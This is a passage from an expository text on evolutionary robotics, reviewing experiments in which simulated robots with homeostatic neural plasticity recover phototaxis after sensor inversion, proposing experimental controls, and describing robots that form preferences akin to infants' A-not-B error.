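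### How much the recovery proves

Phototaxis may also be too easy a test. A robot with only one working sensor can reach a lamp by moving in loops that drift towards the light. Di Paolo's robots drove smoothly to the lamp using both sensors before the swap, but looped afterwards. Williams therefore doubted that they had adapted to the inversion itself, since a looping robot has little need to tell left from right. The behaviour still recovers by Ashby's definition, which requires only a result within bounds. Looping does more to weaken the comparison with people in goggles, who regain their old skills rather than just finding a way round the problem.

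Balaam re-implemented Di Paolo's experiment and saw recovery less often. He also generated random networks of the same size and found that almost 10 per cent of them performed phototaxis without any evolution. At that rate, seven independent random networks would have a slightly better than even chance of including one that performed phototaxis. Undirected plastic changes from one network to another might therefore reach phototaxis fairly soon, but inner stability would still have to explain why they stop there. A convincing test would compare how often the changes stop at phototaxis with how often they stop at something else.

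Di Paolo himself had doubts about the rules. Connections tended to move to the extremes of their range and stay there. The damping factor in the worked example would make this worse, because near a limit it slows movement away from the limit as much as movement towards it. The robots also inherited their initial connections and could find lamps from the start. The experiment therefore showed that the plastic rules could sometimes rebuild the behaviour, but not that they could build it in the first place.

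By 2003 he had replaced the Hebbian rules with the random changes of the battery robot. Random changes don't depend on a learning rate that could have the wrong sign, and the robot finds its curves during its lifetime rather than inheriting them. But the robot has no neurons, and it has to search blindly. Williams kept the neurons and looked for a rule that would push each one in the right direction.

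### Rules that bring a neuron back into range

He started from a practical difficulty with CTRNNs. The curve that converts a neuron's state into its firing rate is steep in the middle and almost flat at the ends. At yᵢ + bᵢ = 6, a small change in the neuron's input changes the firing rate only about a hundredth as much as it does at zero. A neuron that stays on a flat part of the curve is *saturated*. Its output hardly varies, so it cannot pass on a signal or take part in a rhythm.

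Living neurons seem to avoid this by regulating their own activity. When cultured cells from the cerebral cortex fire too much, their excitatory connections all weaken by the same factor, and when the cells fire too little, these connections strengthen. The process takes hours or days, so brief bursts of activity can still carry information. Other neurons adjust their excitability, apparently using the amount of calcium inside the cell as a record of recent firing. Neuroscientists call such processes *homeostatic plasticity* and think they counteract Hebbian learning, which tends to keep strengthening active connections. Williams therefore considered Di Paolo's use of Hebbian rules biologically backwards, although he borrowed the idea of plasticity that switches on when a neuron's activity leaves a given range.

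His facilitation function, ρ, is zero while the firing rate is between 0.25 and 0.75. It rises to 1 as the rate falls to zero and drops to −1 as the rate climbs to one. *Synaptic scaling* changes every incoming connection according to

τw dw/dt = ρ|w|,

and *adaptive bias* changes the neuron's own excitability according to

τb db/dt = ρ.

The time constants τw and τb were usually 40 and 20, compared with 1 to 4 for the neurons. For a neuron firing at 0.9, ρ is −0.6. Per unit of time, its bias falls by 0.03, an excitatory connection of 4 weakens by 0.06, and an inhibitory connection of −4 strengthens by the same amount. All three changes reduce the firing rate, whatever parameters evolution has produced.

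Even so, a neuron doesn't always reach its permitted range. Williams applied the rules to 200 single neurons with random settings, and most reached it. Scaling can shrink a connection towards zero but can't change its sign, so some neurons got stuck with connections near zero. Others had a strong excitatory connection to themselves. When the strength of that connection is above 4, the neuron can have two stable firing rates, one high and one low, and when it is much higher than 4, neither rate is within the permitted range. Plasticity pushes the neuron down from the high rate until it drops to the low one, then pushes it up again. Some neurons escaped this cycle because scaling weakened the connection in time. The rest swung slowly between the two rates for as long as the simulation ran.

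### Stable neurons in a livelier network

Homeostatic plasticity helped signals pass through whole networks, whereas Williams's simulated homeostats had blocked them. He generated many random networks and measured how much the neurons' firing rates changed when he changed the networks' input. He did this before and after a period of homeostatic plasticity, with the plasticity switched off during the measurement.

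Before plasticity, a change of input died out after three neurons in a chain of single neurons, and got no further than the tenth of 25 layers in networks with five neurons per layer. After plasticity, it travelled much further in both. Networks also became more likely to produce their own rhythms. Ten-neuron networks had oscillated from only about 6 per cent of starting states, and did so far more often afterwards. A homeostat unit redraws its settings whenever its output leaves a narrow band, so it learns to suppress the signal itself. This plasticity is slower and has wider bounds, so it places the neuron on the steep part of its response curve without suppressing quick changes.

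Active plasticity also makes a network much slower to settle. Williams started 1,000 ordinary ten-neuron networks from random states, and every one reached a resting state or a repeating cycle, half of them within 47 time steps. With both kinds of plasticity running at their usual speed, only one network in 1,000 did so within 20,000 steps. Williams's results suggest that regulating single neurons can make their network more excitable, although neuroscientists usually describe homeostatic plasticity as stabilising. He thought the same might be true of brains, but warned against relying too heavily on such a simple model.

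Simulated robots with random, unregulated networks almost always spun on the spot and ignored the lamp. Those with synaptic scaling behaved more like moths, approaching the light, veering off and returning. Williams estimated by eye that roughly one in ten of these robots settled into steady phototaxis, although nobody had selected them for it. This is another sign that phototaxis requires little of a network.

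Williams used two harder tasks to test whether regulation helps evolution. A robot with three distance sensors and a five-neuron controller moves sideways along a line while shapes fall towards it. It has to catch every circle in one task, and catch diamonds while avoiding circles in the other. He ran evolution ten times for each kind of controller on each task, with 50 controllers over 500 generations.

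On the catching task, controllers with active plasticity improved faster at first and gave more consistent results from run to run, but the best ordinary controllers eventually overtook them. On the task with two shapes, the plastic controllers mostly failed. Few scored much above the 50 per cent a robot can get by driving away from everything, which avoids all the circles. The best ordinary controllers swept rapidly from side to side under the falling shape and widened or narrowed the sweep at the last moment. Williams suspected that constantly changing connections made such fine control too unreliable.

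Plasticity was more useful when Williams let it run for 6,000 time steps before each trial and then switched it off. Controllers became good at catching several hundred generations sooner, though it made no real difference to the task of telling two shapes apart. Setting each neuron's bias to minus half the sum of its incoming connection weights worked as well on catching and better on the shapes task. This gives the network a resting state in which every neuron sits at the steepest point of its curve, where it responds most to small changes in input. Boonyanit Mathayomchan and Randall Beer had shown in 2002 that these *centre-crossing* networks evolve walking rhythms more readily than ordinary ones. For Williams's tasks, then, the benefit came from starting with sensitive neurons. Regulating them during the robot's life added nothing on catching and hindered the robot when it had to tell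 two shapes apart.

### Robots that never lose the lamp

In Williams's adaptive bias, a neuron can settle anywhere inside a wide range. Di Paolo had earlier tried a much stricter version, which acts all the time and pulls each neuron's average firing rate to exactly one half. Di Paolo, in *Evolving robust robots using homeostatic oscillators*, lets the bias of each neuron follow

τb db/dt = −(b + y).

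The bias moves toward the negative of the neuron's state, so it soon cancels any lasting change in input. Because the bias lags, the neuron overshoots and swings back, and the network oscillates. In the network Di Paolo analysed, a cycle took about nine time units, while each lamp stayed lit for 300 to 500. No single neuron could hold information about the lamp for long, because its firing rate returned to its average within about a cycle.

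Evolution nevertheless produced robots that seek light. The robot drives forwards, rotates on the spot through about three-quarters of a turn, backs up in roughly the same direction, rotates again and drives on. Light alters the timing of the oscillations and so the size of the turns, which bends the path towards the lamp. These oscillating robots are slow, averaging between 0.35 and 0.42 on a score that rewards getting close quickly, compared with 0.56 for robots with ordinary CTRNNs.

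When Di Paolo swapped the sensors, however, the robots with the fastest oscillations continued along their paths unaffected. They did the same when he removed one sensor and moved the other to the middle. Any forward-facing sensor was enough for them. The ordinary robot he examined in detail depended heavily on one of its two sensors and was almost helpless without it.

Fast oscillation alone did not explain this robustness. Di Paolo repeated the experiment using a standard model of oscillating neurons, the FitzHugh–Nagumo equations, which don't force average activity back to a fixed level. These robots scored about 0.4 with normal sensors but kept less than one per cent of that score after a sensor swap. Robots also lost their robustness when the strength of each neuron's compensation could evolve. Di Paolo hypothesised that a system is likely to be robust if its parts can't specialise,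 because it then has to rely on co-ordination among all of them. Five evolved robots per condition provide little evidence for this.

Di Paolo calls the result *robustness* rather than adaptation because he never saw a period in which the robots failed. The distinction also matters for his 2000 experiment, since a robot that works with swapped sensors may have reorganised itself or may always have moved in a way that didn't depend on how its sensors were arranged. Only their initial failure and slow recovery show that those earlier robots reorganised themselves. The oscillating robots have homeostatic neurons and stable behaviour, but they lack a second feedback loop of Ashby's kind, because their neurons compensate continuously and never trigger a search for new connections.

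In 2004, Hoinville and Hénaff combined the two approaches in a controller for a simulated leg that had to maintain a target speed. The controller used Hebbian rules, a version of the centre-crossing idea and a procedure that kept the total size of a neuron's incoming connections constant. Williams objected that neither of the supposedly homeostatic parts depended on how fast the neuron was firing. The controller had also evolved under the same changes in friction and target speed that were later used to test it, so its success showed that it met its fitness function. Di Paolo's sensor swap was a fairer test because his robots had never encountered one before.

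### When regulation restores a function

These experiments mostly measured how often a robot recovered, while later work has tried to predict recovery. In *Analysis of Ultrastability in Small Dynamical Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013), Eduardo Izquierdo, Miguel Aguilera and Randall Beer used circuits small enough for a researcher to study the neurons and their changing parameters together as one dynamical system. In *Characterizing the Role of Homeostatic Plasticity in Central Pattern Generators* (2023), Stolting, Beer and Izquierdo applied Williams's mechanism to circuits that produce rhythms, and published the code.

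In *When Can Activity-Dependent Homeostatic Plasticity Maintain Circuit-Level Dynamic Properties*, Stolting and Beer (2025) studied the rhythm that drives part of a crustacean's stomach, in which three groups of neurons fire bursts in a fixed order. Each neuron regulates only its own average activity, which contains no information about the order, so it isn't obvious how regulation could preserve the rhythm. They optimised 100 CTRNNs to produce the right order and put two parameters of each under homeostatic control. They then optimised the regulation ten times for each network, adjusting the target range and the period over which each neuron averages its activity, so that the rhythm would return after a disturbance to the two parameters.

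Some of these mechanisms restored the rhythm every time, some only after certain disturbances, and some failed. The outcome depended on the parameter values at which the circuit settled. Each of the two regulated neurons has a set of parameter values that puts its average activity on target, and regulation brings the circuit near the point where these sets cross. Regulation restores the rhythm if the circuit produces the correct rhythm at that point. Otherwise, it can make a working circuit lose its rhythm even as it brings every neuron to its target.

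Evolved plasticity doesn't need homeostasis to cope with unfamiliar damage. In *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks* (2020), Elias Najarro and Sebastian Risi evolved a separate Hebbian rule for every connection, but started each life with new random connection strengths. Their simulated four-legged robot learned to walk in under 100 time steps, even with bodily damage it had not met during evolution. It received no reward or error signal during its life, and its neurons had no set range of activity to return to. This answers Di Paolo's worry about inherited connections, since the rules had to build the behaviour from random connections. A robot's recovery is therefore poor evidence, by itself, that inner stability caused it.

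## Checking that inner stability and good behaviour depend on each other

Before attributing a robot's recovery to inner stability, a researcher has to rule out that its neurons could have become stable while it was still missing the lamps. This is hardly a concern for the battery robot, because its charging equation makes light the only source of charge. Stability and behaviour are much less tightly linked in the neural robots. The fitness function in Di Paolo's 2000 experiment rewarded both finding lamps and keeping neurons inside their homeostatic regions, and a controller can do both without either depending on the other.

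A Braitenberg vehicle with two neurons can have both inner stability and good behaviour without either depending on the other. Each neuron drives one motor and receives input only from the light sensor on the opposite side, with a sensor strength of 1 and a bias of zero. If a sensor's reading cannot exceed 1, as in the robots that Santos and colleagues simulated, then yᵢ + bᵢ always stays between 0 and 1, so the neurons can never leave a homeostatic region from −2 to 2. The vehicle drives to every lamp, so it would score well on both behaviour and stability. After a sensor inversion, it drives away from every lamp, but its neurons are still stable, so its plasticity never switches on and it never recovers.

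Di Paolo's fitness function could not penalise this flaw, because he never swapped the sensors during evolution. Two controllers that work identically with normal sensors get the same score, even if only one of them would become unstable after a swap and so have a chance of recovering.

### Stable failure and unstable success

A robot's neurons can be inside or outside their regions while it finds or misses lamps, which gives four combinations.

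| | Robot finds lamps | Robot misses lamps |
|---|---|---|
| **Neurons inside their regions** | Connections stay as they are and the behaviour lasts. This fits a link between the two but doesn't prove one, since evolution selected for both. | Connections stay as they are and the failure is permanent. Inner stability does not depend on good behaviour. |
| **Neurons outside their regions** | Connections change although nothing is wrong, and the robot may lose the behaviour. Good behaviour does not depend on inner stability. | Connections change and the robot may recover. The search has begun, but it could end in either kind of stability. |

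To recover, a robot must rarely or never be internally stable while its behaviour is failing, because a stable robot stops searching. To keep the recovered behaviour, it must rarely be unstable while succeeding, because continuing changes can undo that behaviour. The claim that inner stability and good behaviour depend on each other therefore needs separate evidence for each condition.

In the 2000 experiment, Di Paolo found that the loss of phototaxis destabilised the neurons in most cases, but not in all. In the remaining cases, the neurons stayed stable, at least at first, even though the robot had lost phototaxis. A robot that never recovers may be stuck in this way, or it may keep changing its connections without finding any that work. The first kind of failure calls for a tighter link between neurons and behaviour, and the second for better rules for changing the connections.

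To tell whether a network is stable, the researcher has to measure the neurons themselves as well as the connections. Connections that stick at the limits of their range, as Di Paolo's tended to, stop changing even if the neuron they feed is still far too active. Williams had seen Hebbian rules push CTRNNs into this condition in his own unpublished trials, and doubted that Di Paolo's robots were as stable inside as the theory required.

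A level of inner activity can reliably indicate good behaviour if it occurs only in circuits that work. In another analysis of the crustacean stomach rhythm, Stolting and Beer (2025) found such levels of average activity, but only within a fraction of the possible circuits. Within that set, regulation that aims for one of these levels cannot settle in a circuit with the wrong rhythm, and it is sure to restore the correct rhythm after some disturbances. A disturbance that takes the circuit outside the set removes this guarantee, so the link between inner stability and good behaviour depends on what happens to a controller as well as on how it is built.

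### Making it harder to be stable away from the lamp

One remedy for stable failure is to give the neurons random noise that grows with the robot's distance from the lamp. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one-twentieth of the distance, and a neuron would otherwise rest in the middle of a region from −2 to 2. The noise takes the neuron out of its region about once in 16,000 readings at 10 units from the lamp, and half the time at 60 units. The two-neuron vehicle could no longer flee with its neurons at rest, because they would leave their regions more often the further it got from the lamp.

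The noise also affects a robot that is doing well. Each new lamp appears some distance away, so every approach begins with noisy neurons. At 40 units, the neuron in this example is outside its region about a third of the time. The robot's connections would change a little on each approach, which is unstable success, and over many lamps the changes could ruin a good controller. Plasticity would have to be slow enough to do little damage during a normal approach but fast enough to help a robot that keeps missing. The arrangement is also somewhat artificial, because nothing in the robot's body explains why distance from a lamp should make its neurons noisy, whereas light charges a battery for a physical reason.

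In 2008 Hiroyuki Iizuka and Di Paolo changed the criteria for selecting evolved controllers. A controller's neurons had to stay stable while a simple simulated vehicle performed the desired behaviour, and become unstable otherwise. A controller whose neurons are always stable, like the two-neuron vehicle's, would fail the second requirement.

They also dealt with how easily a robot gets stuck when it loses sight of the lamp. Its sensors then give the network no input, and the network's activity typically settles into a resting state or a repeating cycle, so the motors repeat the same movement. If the neurons are inside their regions, an ordinary homeostatic controller doesn't change the connections, and the robot can circle in the dark indefinitely. The extended controller changes the connections when there is no sensory input. This revives the network's activity and produces new movements,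 any of which may bring the lamp back into view. Iizuka and Di Paolo took further measures to keep the activity varied, including some to stop connections from sticking at the ends of their range.

When the vehicle's body changed, the extended controllers performed much better than simpler ones that evolution had selected only for being stable while behaving well. They also adapted better to changes they had never encountered, which is important because selection could not have prepared them for those particular changes.

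The comparison doesn't show which part of the design caused the improvement. The extended controllers differed from the simpler ones in how evolution selected them, in what happened when their sensors detected nothing, and in how well their networks stayed varied. A robot that keeps trying new movements in the dark will probably find the lamp eventually, whether or not its neurons are stable. If that explains most of the improvement, the experiment supports exploration more than homeostasis. Testing the simpler controllers with only the same induced changes added would help to settle this.

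### A robot that switches without losing stability

Santos and colleagues made selection depend even more on the link between inner stability and good behaviour. Their robots lived for 15,000 seconds, and the sensors switched between normal and swapped every 250 seconds, giving 30 periods of each. In the swapped periods, the fitness function favoured robots that were internally unstable and failed at the task during the first half of their lives, then were stable and succeeded during the second.

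Unlike Di Paolo's robots of 2000, these robots had evolved to cope with this exact swap. Santos and colleagues also assumed that unfamiliar conditions make the neurons unstable. The experiment therefore can't show that a link between inner stability and good behaviour would appear without selection for it, but it does reveal in unusual detail what happens inside a robot that has one.

Santos and colleagues ran the best robot 10,000 times. When the sensors first switched, it turned on the spot and moved only slightly towards the lamp until they switched back. Its success with swapped sensors then rose steadily for about 10,000 seconds, even though the fitness function penalised that success for the first 7,500. The speed of recovery seems to have depended on the gradual plastic changes rather than on the schedule in the fitness function.

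The stability score for swapped periods rose mainly between 5,000 and 10,000 seconds, after the behaviour had already begun to improve. Santos and colleagues explain that the neurons were moving towards their regions all along, but the score could rise only once they began to cross the edge. The formula for the score is also rather blunt:

stability score = 1 / (1 + exp(u/70 − 7)),

where *u* counts how often a neuron is outside its region, out of a possible 7,500 in each period. A fall in *u* from 3,000 to 1,000 leaves the score below 0.001, while a robot with a *u* of 200 still scores 0.98. Either way, the robot was getting better at reaching the lamp well before its neurons were stable. That is unlike the homeostat, which typically failed on one setting after another and then succeeded all at once.

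By the end of its life the robot found the lamp with its sensors normal or swapped. When the sensors switched, its neurons changed their pattern of activity without leaving their regions, so the connection strengths stayed the same. Santos and colleagues tracked the resting state the network was heading towards, which shifts as the robot moves. It travelled among four clusters of positions, in one order with normal sensors and in the reverse order with swapped sensors.

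A robot therefore doesn't need to lose inner stability to switch between two ways of moving that it has already acquired. Anyone who first examined this robot late in its life would see it cope with a sensor inversion immediately, and would have no reason to think homeostasis was involved. Defenders of homeostatic adaptation can answer that Ashby's theory predicts this, since the homeostat also stopped changing once it had found settings that suited a connection in both directions. Santos and colleagues themselves present their result as confirming Ashby's in a more complex setting. This is a good answer, but it limits the claim to the period of adaptation, when homeostasis may explain how the robot acquires its connections. The sensorimotor loop explains how the robot uses those connections afterwards.

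As the robot adapted to swapped sensors, its inner activity with normal sensors also changed, although it kept reaching the lamp throughout. Its neurons were stable under at least three different patterns of activity, two with normal sensors and one with swapped. This weakens the idea that a disturbed robot must return to phototaxis because its neurons can be stable only under the old pattern of light. All three patterns produced phototaxis, but the fitness function had rewarded the combination of stability and phototaxis. Santos and colleagues did not expect every adaptation to disturb older behaviour in this way. With only three neurons, all connected to one another, almost any change affects everything, whereas a brain can probably keep more of its patterns separate.

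### Adaptation without a separate slow mechanism

*Adapting to Your Body* (Fine, Di Paolo and Izquierdo, 2007) posed a more direct challenge with a robot that had no separate mechanism for slow adaptation. The robot still kept up its phototaxis through large, disruptive changes to its sensors. An analysis of the network showed that the robot reacted to light differently depending on the current arrangement of its sensors.

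A network can change how it reacts without changing its connections if its activity preserves some trace of the past. For example, a neuron that strongly excites itself can stay at either a high or a low firing rate, and that rate can alter how the other neurons respond to light. The robot's reactions would then change whenever something switched the neuron from one rate to the other. Fine and colleagues could only begin to explain what caused the transitions in their robot, and even that required them to consider variables in both the environment and the network.

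Their result shows that a robot can adapt to altered sensors without homeostatic plasticity, though homeostatic plasticity may still have helped the robots that had it. Recovery alone is therefore poor evidence of a homeostatic cause, as Najarro and Risi's walking robot also shows.

Defenders have two replies. The first is that a network with fixed connections can react only in ways that evolution has already built in, while plasticity can produce connections that no ancestor had. If so, homeostatic robots should have the advantage when a disturbance is really new, which researchers can test. The second is that Ashby's parameters need not be connection strengths. A neuron that changes slowly is nearly constant relative to its faster neighbours, so it could act as a parameter for them. This is true, but defenders who argue this also have to identify an inner variable that makes the slow neuron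 change when it goes out of bounds. Otherwise any system that alters its behaviour would count as ultrastable, and the claim about homeostasis would have no content.

### How to test the link

A researcher who wants to know whether homeostasis caused a recovery should first run the robot for a long time in normal conditions. *Flexible and Stable Pattern Generation by Evolving Constrained Plastic Neurocontrollers*, a study of a one-legged walking robot, notes that controllers with plastic connections often become unstable when a simulation runs longer than the short trials used in evolution. Recovery can take a hundred times as long as one approach to a lamp, so the run should cover several hundred lamps. If the robot stops finding lamps even though nothing has disturbed it, a later failure may not be due to the disturbance. If it keeps finding lamps and its connections settle, the run is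 a sound baseline. If it keeps finding lamps while its connections go on changing, the changes may be harmless, or the behaviour may depend on them.

The next step is to expose the robot to a disturbance that its ancestors never met, while continuously recording its neurons and its behaviour. If the robot carries on as before, it is robust, like Di Paolo's oscillating robots, and the test provides no evidence about adaptation. If it fails while its neurons stay in their stable regions, the link between stability and behaviour is missing. If the neurons leave those regions and later return while the robot is still missing lamps, the search for stability has ended without restoring phototaxis. The result is promising if the robot fails, becomes unstable, and regains its stability only when it is finding lamps again. It should then run for several hundred more lamps, since a robot that comes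 across phototaxis by chance may soon lose it.

The promising robots then repeat the test with their plasticity frozen. In a simulation, the researcher can make an exact copy of a robot at the moment of the disturbance and hold the copy's connections constant. If the copy recovers too, plasticity was unnecessary and the explanation lies in the network's activity, as in the robot of Fine and colleagues. If only the original recovers, plasticity played some part, though not necessarily by repairing the controller. Di Paolo (2003) pointed out in *Evolving spike-timing-dependent plasticity for single-trial learning in robots* that learning does not in general require changes in connections, and that such changes can serve other purposes. Stolting, Beer and Izquierdo found rhythms that depended entirely on homeostatic plasticity, even when it acted much more slowly than the neurons, so freezing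 plasticity in such a circuit would abolish the rhythm even if nothing needed repair.

Testing two more copies of the robot can distinguish these cases. The first has normal sensors, and its connections are frozen before the disturbance. If it stops finding lamps, plasticity was helping to produce the behaviour from the start. The second has its connections frozen after recovery. If it still finds lamps with the disturbance in place, its new connections are enough to sustain the recovered behaviour. If it doesn't, the recovered behaviour depends on the connections continuing to change. Iizuka and Di Paolo also froze the connections in their work on robots with preferences.

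Even when plasticity is necessary, homeostasis may not be. To test this, a researcher could record when plasticity switches on in one robot and impose that schedule on another, which psychologists call a yoked control. The yoked robot's connections change by the same rules and about as much, but at times unrelated to the activity of its own neurons. If yoked robots recover as often as the homeostatic robots and stay recovered, undirected change is sufficient. If they find phototaxis as often but then lose it, homeostasis contributes by stopping the changes at the right point. If they rarely find it, the timing or direction of the homeostatic changes must be guiding the search.

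Balaam found that almost 10 per cent of random networks perform phototaxis. If plastic changes only moved the robots from one random network to another, we would expect roughly one in ten to be finding lamps at any given moment. About half of Di Paolo's stable controllers recovered, which is well above that rate. But his robots started from networks that already worked with normal sensors, and other working networks may be common near those. A yoked control would be a fairer comparison than random networks because it would start from the same working networks.

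The control robots' neurons also need checking for homeostasis. In the one-legged robot of *Flexible and Stable Pattern Generation by Evolving Constrained Plastic Neurocontrollers*, homeostasis evolved through Hebbian plasticity although the controller had no active homeostatic mechanism. New controllers evolved without a homeostatic trigger may also become homeostatic, in which case equal recovery in the two groups would not count against homeostasis. Imposing the schedule on already evolved controllers avoids this problem, because they have no further generations in which to adjust.

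These tests need to be repeated over many evolutionary runs. The 10,000 trials that Santos and colleagues gave their best robot show how consistently that one robot behaves, but they are not 10,000 independent pieces of evidence about homeostasis. Controllers from the same run share ancestors and often share a solution, so each run should count as one piece of evidence. Suppose homeostatic controllers recover in five of ten runs and yoked ones in two of ten. If the two kinds were equally good, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about a third of the time. With the same proportions in 50 runs of each kind, it would arise less than 1% of the time.

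The count should include runs that never produced a usable controller. Di Paolo's figure of about a half covers only controllers that had passed his long test, so the proportion of all his evolved controllers that could recover was lower. This matters when comparing designs, because a kind of plasticity that makes recovery more likely may also make a good controller harder to evolve, as Williams found on the task with two shapes. If homeostatic controllers recover more often across all runs, the benefit is general. If they do so only in some runs, the researcher has to find out what sets those controllers apart. Stolting and Beer did this when they used where each circuit would settle to predict which forms of regulation would restore its rhythm.

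## Building robots that form preferences and habits

The need to survive cannot explain why an agent sticks with one of two equally good options. Di Paolo's battery robot could drive straight to a lamp or spiral in on it, and both kept its charge within bounds. Most animals could survive on several diets and in several places, yet they tend to settle on some of these and keep to them. Researchers have therefore tried to build robots that settle on one way of behaving and keep to it for a while.

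Iizuka and Di Paolo (2007), in *Toward Spinozist Robotics*, defined a *preference* as the strength with which an agent carries out a choice, and measured it by how well the choice withstands disturbance. Counting choices is not enough, because a robot that always drives to the nearest lamp will visit red lamps most often if somebody keeps putting them nearby. A preference in their sense also lasts for a while but is not permanent.

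A network with two stable patterns of activity, one for each option, would have only some of these properties. It would switch patterns only when noise disturbed it, so every change of choice would be an accident. Iizuka and Di Paolo wanted the robot's own past behaviour to make one choice less stable and another more stable. They took inspiration from the seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza, who held that each thing strives to persevere in its being. In Ashby's terms, they counted a robot as in tension while its state was changing its connections, and as satisfied while those connections stayed the same.

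### Two lights and two homeostatic regions

The simulated robot has two motors and separate pairs of sensors for two kinds of light, A and B. Its controller is a CTRNN with ten neurons. Four receive sensor input and two drive the motors. These six have one homeostatic region each, as in Di Paolo's original design. Each of the other four has two regions, one for firing rates from 0.15 to 0.4 and the other from 0.6 to 0.85. Iizuka and Di Paolo assigned one region to approaching A and the other to approaching B. To reduce bias, they gave A the upper region in two of these neurons and the lower region in the other two.

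Plasticity pushes a neuron's firing rate towards the region on its side of 0.5. At a rate of 0.45, the neuron's incoming connections shift towards inhibition until the rate falls into the lower region. At 0.55, they shift towards excitation until the rate rises into the upper region. Because the learning rates cannot be negative, plasticity always pushes the firing rate in the right direction, which Di Paolo's rules of 2000 did not guarantee.

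Evolution worked on a population of 60 controllers. In some trials the robot met a single light and had to approach it. In others it met one light of each kind, and had to approach the steady one and ignore the one that flickered. Each run consisted of eight trials, but only the last three counted, so that slow plastic changes had time to settle. The score for a trial was

(F_D + F_P) × F_H.

F_D is the proportion by which the robot reduced its distance to the target, and F_P is the proportion of the trial it spent within 15 units of it. F_H is a score averaged over all the neurons and the whole trial. A neuron scores 1 while it is in the region assigned to the target light, 0 while in the region assigned to the other light, and 0.5 elsewhere. If a robot starts 120 units away, finishes 12 units away and spends 30 per cent of the trial within 15 units of the light, the sum in the brackets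 is 1.2. The robot scores 1.2 if F_H is 1 but 0.6 if F_H is 0.5, so selection favours robots that approach each light with their neurons in the matching regions.

Evolution easily produced robots that approached both lights, but it less easily produced robots that tied each approach to its own region. Iizuka and Di Paolo therefore studied one successful robot in depth and left statistics over many robots to later work. Its behaviour and internal activity remained stable through more than 100 presentations of light A. Its internal activity was less reliable with light B, as one or two of the internal neurons sometimes stayed in the region for A while the robot approached B. Only four neurons had separate regions for the two lights.

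### Four changes in a hundred choices

For the main test, Iizuka and Di Paolo showed the robot 100 pairs of lights, one of each kind, and made both steady. This situation had never come up during the robot's evolution, and the robot no longer had a cue for where to go. It wandered past the first pair while its connections were still settling. After that it always went to one of the two lights. It changed its choice only four times, whereas choosing by coin toss would have produced about fifty changes.

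They then repeated the sequence and froze the connections, once at the 20th pair and once at the 50th. Each time, the robot stayed with the light it had been choosing for the rest of the period they tested. This suggests that the changes of choice depended on plasticity, but there were only two frozen runs. Over a larger set of ordinary runs, the robot averaged only 1.16 changes per 100 pairs. If changes came at random at that rate, a robot with working plasticity would have about a 40 per cent chance of going 80 pairs without a change. The frozen runs are stronger evidence than this figure suggests, because they repeated a sequence in which the unfrozen robot did change.

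Next, Iizuka and Di Paolo swapped the positions of the two lights while the robot was on its way to A, a journey of about 750 time steps. If they swapped them early, the robot turned and found A in its new place. If they waited until after step 350, the robot was so close that B, now directly ahead, stimulated it strongly, and it stayed with B. For swaps in between, the result depended on which way the robot was facing. The preference could withstand a moderate disturbance but not a strong one.

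In the most informative tests, Iizuka and Di Paolo removed one of the lights. When A vanished early in the approach and B took its place, the robot did not go to B, although evolution had selected it for approaching any light that appeared alone. It also usually ignored B when A vanished and B stayed where it was. When they removed B and put A in its position, the robot found A, so it could evidently detect a light there. The robot's state and the brightness of the light were the same in both cases, so the network must have responded differently to the two kinds of light.

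The surroundings also affected how long a preference lasted. Normally each new pair of lights appeared in a random direction, and the robot changed its preference an average of 1.16 times per 100 pairs. When Iizuka and Di Paolo always placed A 45 degrees to the robot's right and B 45 degrees to its left, both 130 units away, the average fell to 0.25. When the lights stayed in one place for an equally long time, it fell to 0.039, though the robot was then also sitting beside a bright light, which is a hard position to leave. Variation in what the robot encountered therefore caused much of the switching. Iizuka and Di Paolo attribute the few changes that occurred with stationary lights to the interaction of the network with its surroundings.

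### Measuring commitment

Iizuka and Di Paolo wanted to know how easily the robot might have visited the other light, which a record of its visits does not show. They copied the complete state of its body and network at a chosen moment, then restarted it from that state many times and recorded where it went. They varied the angles of the two lights between runs but always kept their distances equal. The robot's *commitment* to a light is strong if it goes to that light from nearly every arrangement, and weak if its choice depends on the arrangement.

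At the 20th pair of the main run, the robot was committed to B and approached it in nearly every arrangement of the lights. It sometimes turned away from an A light directly in front of it to search for a B light that its sensors could not yet detect. At the 50th pair, it was almost as strongly committed to A. At the 25th and 95th pairs, where it went depended on the angles of the lights. After its preference changed from B to A, its commitment to A was weak at first, and the share of arrangements in which it approached A stayed near one half for some time before rising.

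*How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour* (Di Paolo and Iizuka, 2007) describes the same alternation in everyday life. A person absorbed in a task ignores distractions, but may have no definite goal for a while after finishing it. A car horn might then make the person look out of the window, notice that the garden needs work and go out to do it, though the same horn would have had no effect an hour earlier. The paper argues that robotics has concentrated on the absorbed state and on recovering from interruptions to it, and has neglected the open state in which new goals form. It offers the preference robot as a better model of autonomy than a robot that gives itself instructions.

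An experimenter can measure a robot's commitment by moving the lights and seeing how much the outcome varies. This is more practical than asking how much of the robot's behaviour comes from inside it, a question with no clear answer because both the network and the lights contribute to every movement. But the measure requires exact copies of the robot's state, which are easy to make in a simulation and nearly impossible to make of an animal.

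It also applies only to the options that the designer has provided. Iizuka and Di Paolo placed both stable regions by hand and used the fitness function to link each one to a light, which they say severely limits the robot's autonomy. They suggested that a robot would come closer to creating its own goals if its stable regions formed as a result of what it did. They had not yet compared the robot's network with networks that lacked plasticity, so the experiment does not establish that a lasting preference needs homeostatic neurons.

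### Infants who search in the wrong place

The robot that kept looking for a vanished light resembles an infant in an experiment by the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. An experimenter hides a toy at place A several times, and the infant finds it. The experimenter then hides it at place B while the infant watches. Infants between seven and twelve months old often reach for A again, which psychologists call the *A-not-B error*. Piaget concluded that infants this age do not yet understand that an object continues to exist independently of them.

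Later researchers proposed a simpler explanation, that repeated reaching leaves a trace that makes the same reach more likely next time. This fits the finding that even infants of eight and ten months search correctly if the experimenter stands them up from a sitting position before the B trials. Standing up should not improve an infant's understanding of objects, but it could well weaken a memory of how to move while sitting.

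Wood and Di Paolo tested the idea in 2007 with simulated robots that had plastic CTRNNs and two homeostatic regions, one for each place. According to Iizuka and Di Paolo, the robots reproduced the infants' pattern of errors, and the errors disappeared with age as they do in infants. The robots had no concept of a hidden object, so the pattern can arise without one. Infants may still make the error for a different reason. A stricter test would be to change the robot's body between the A and B trials and see whether the error vanishes, as it does when an infant stands up.

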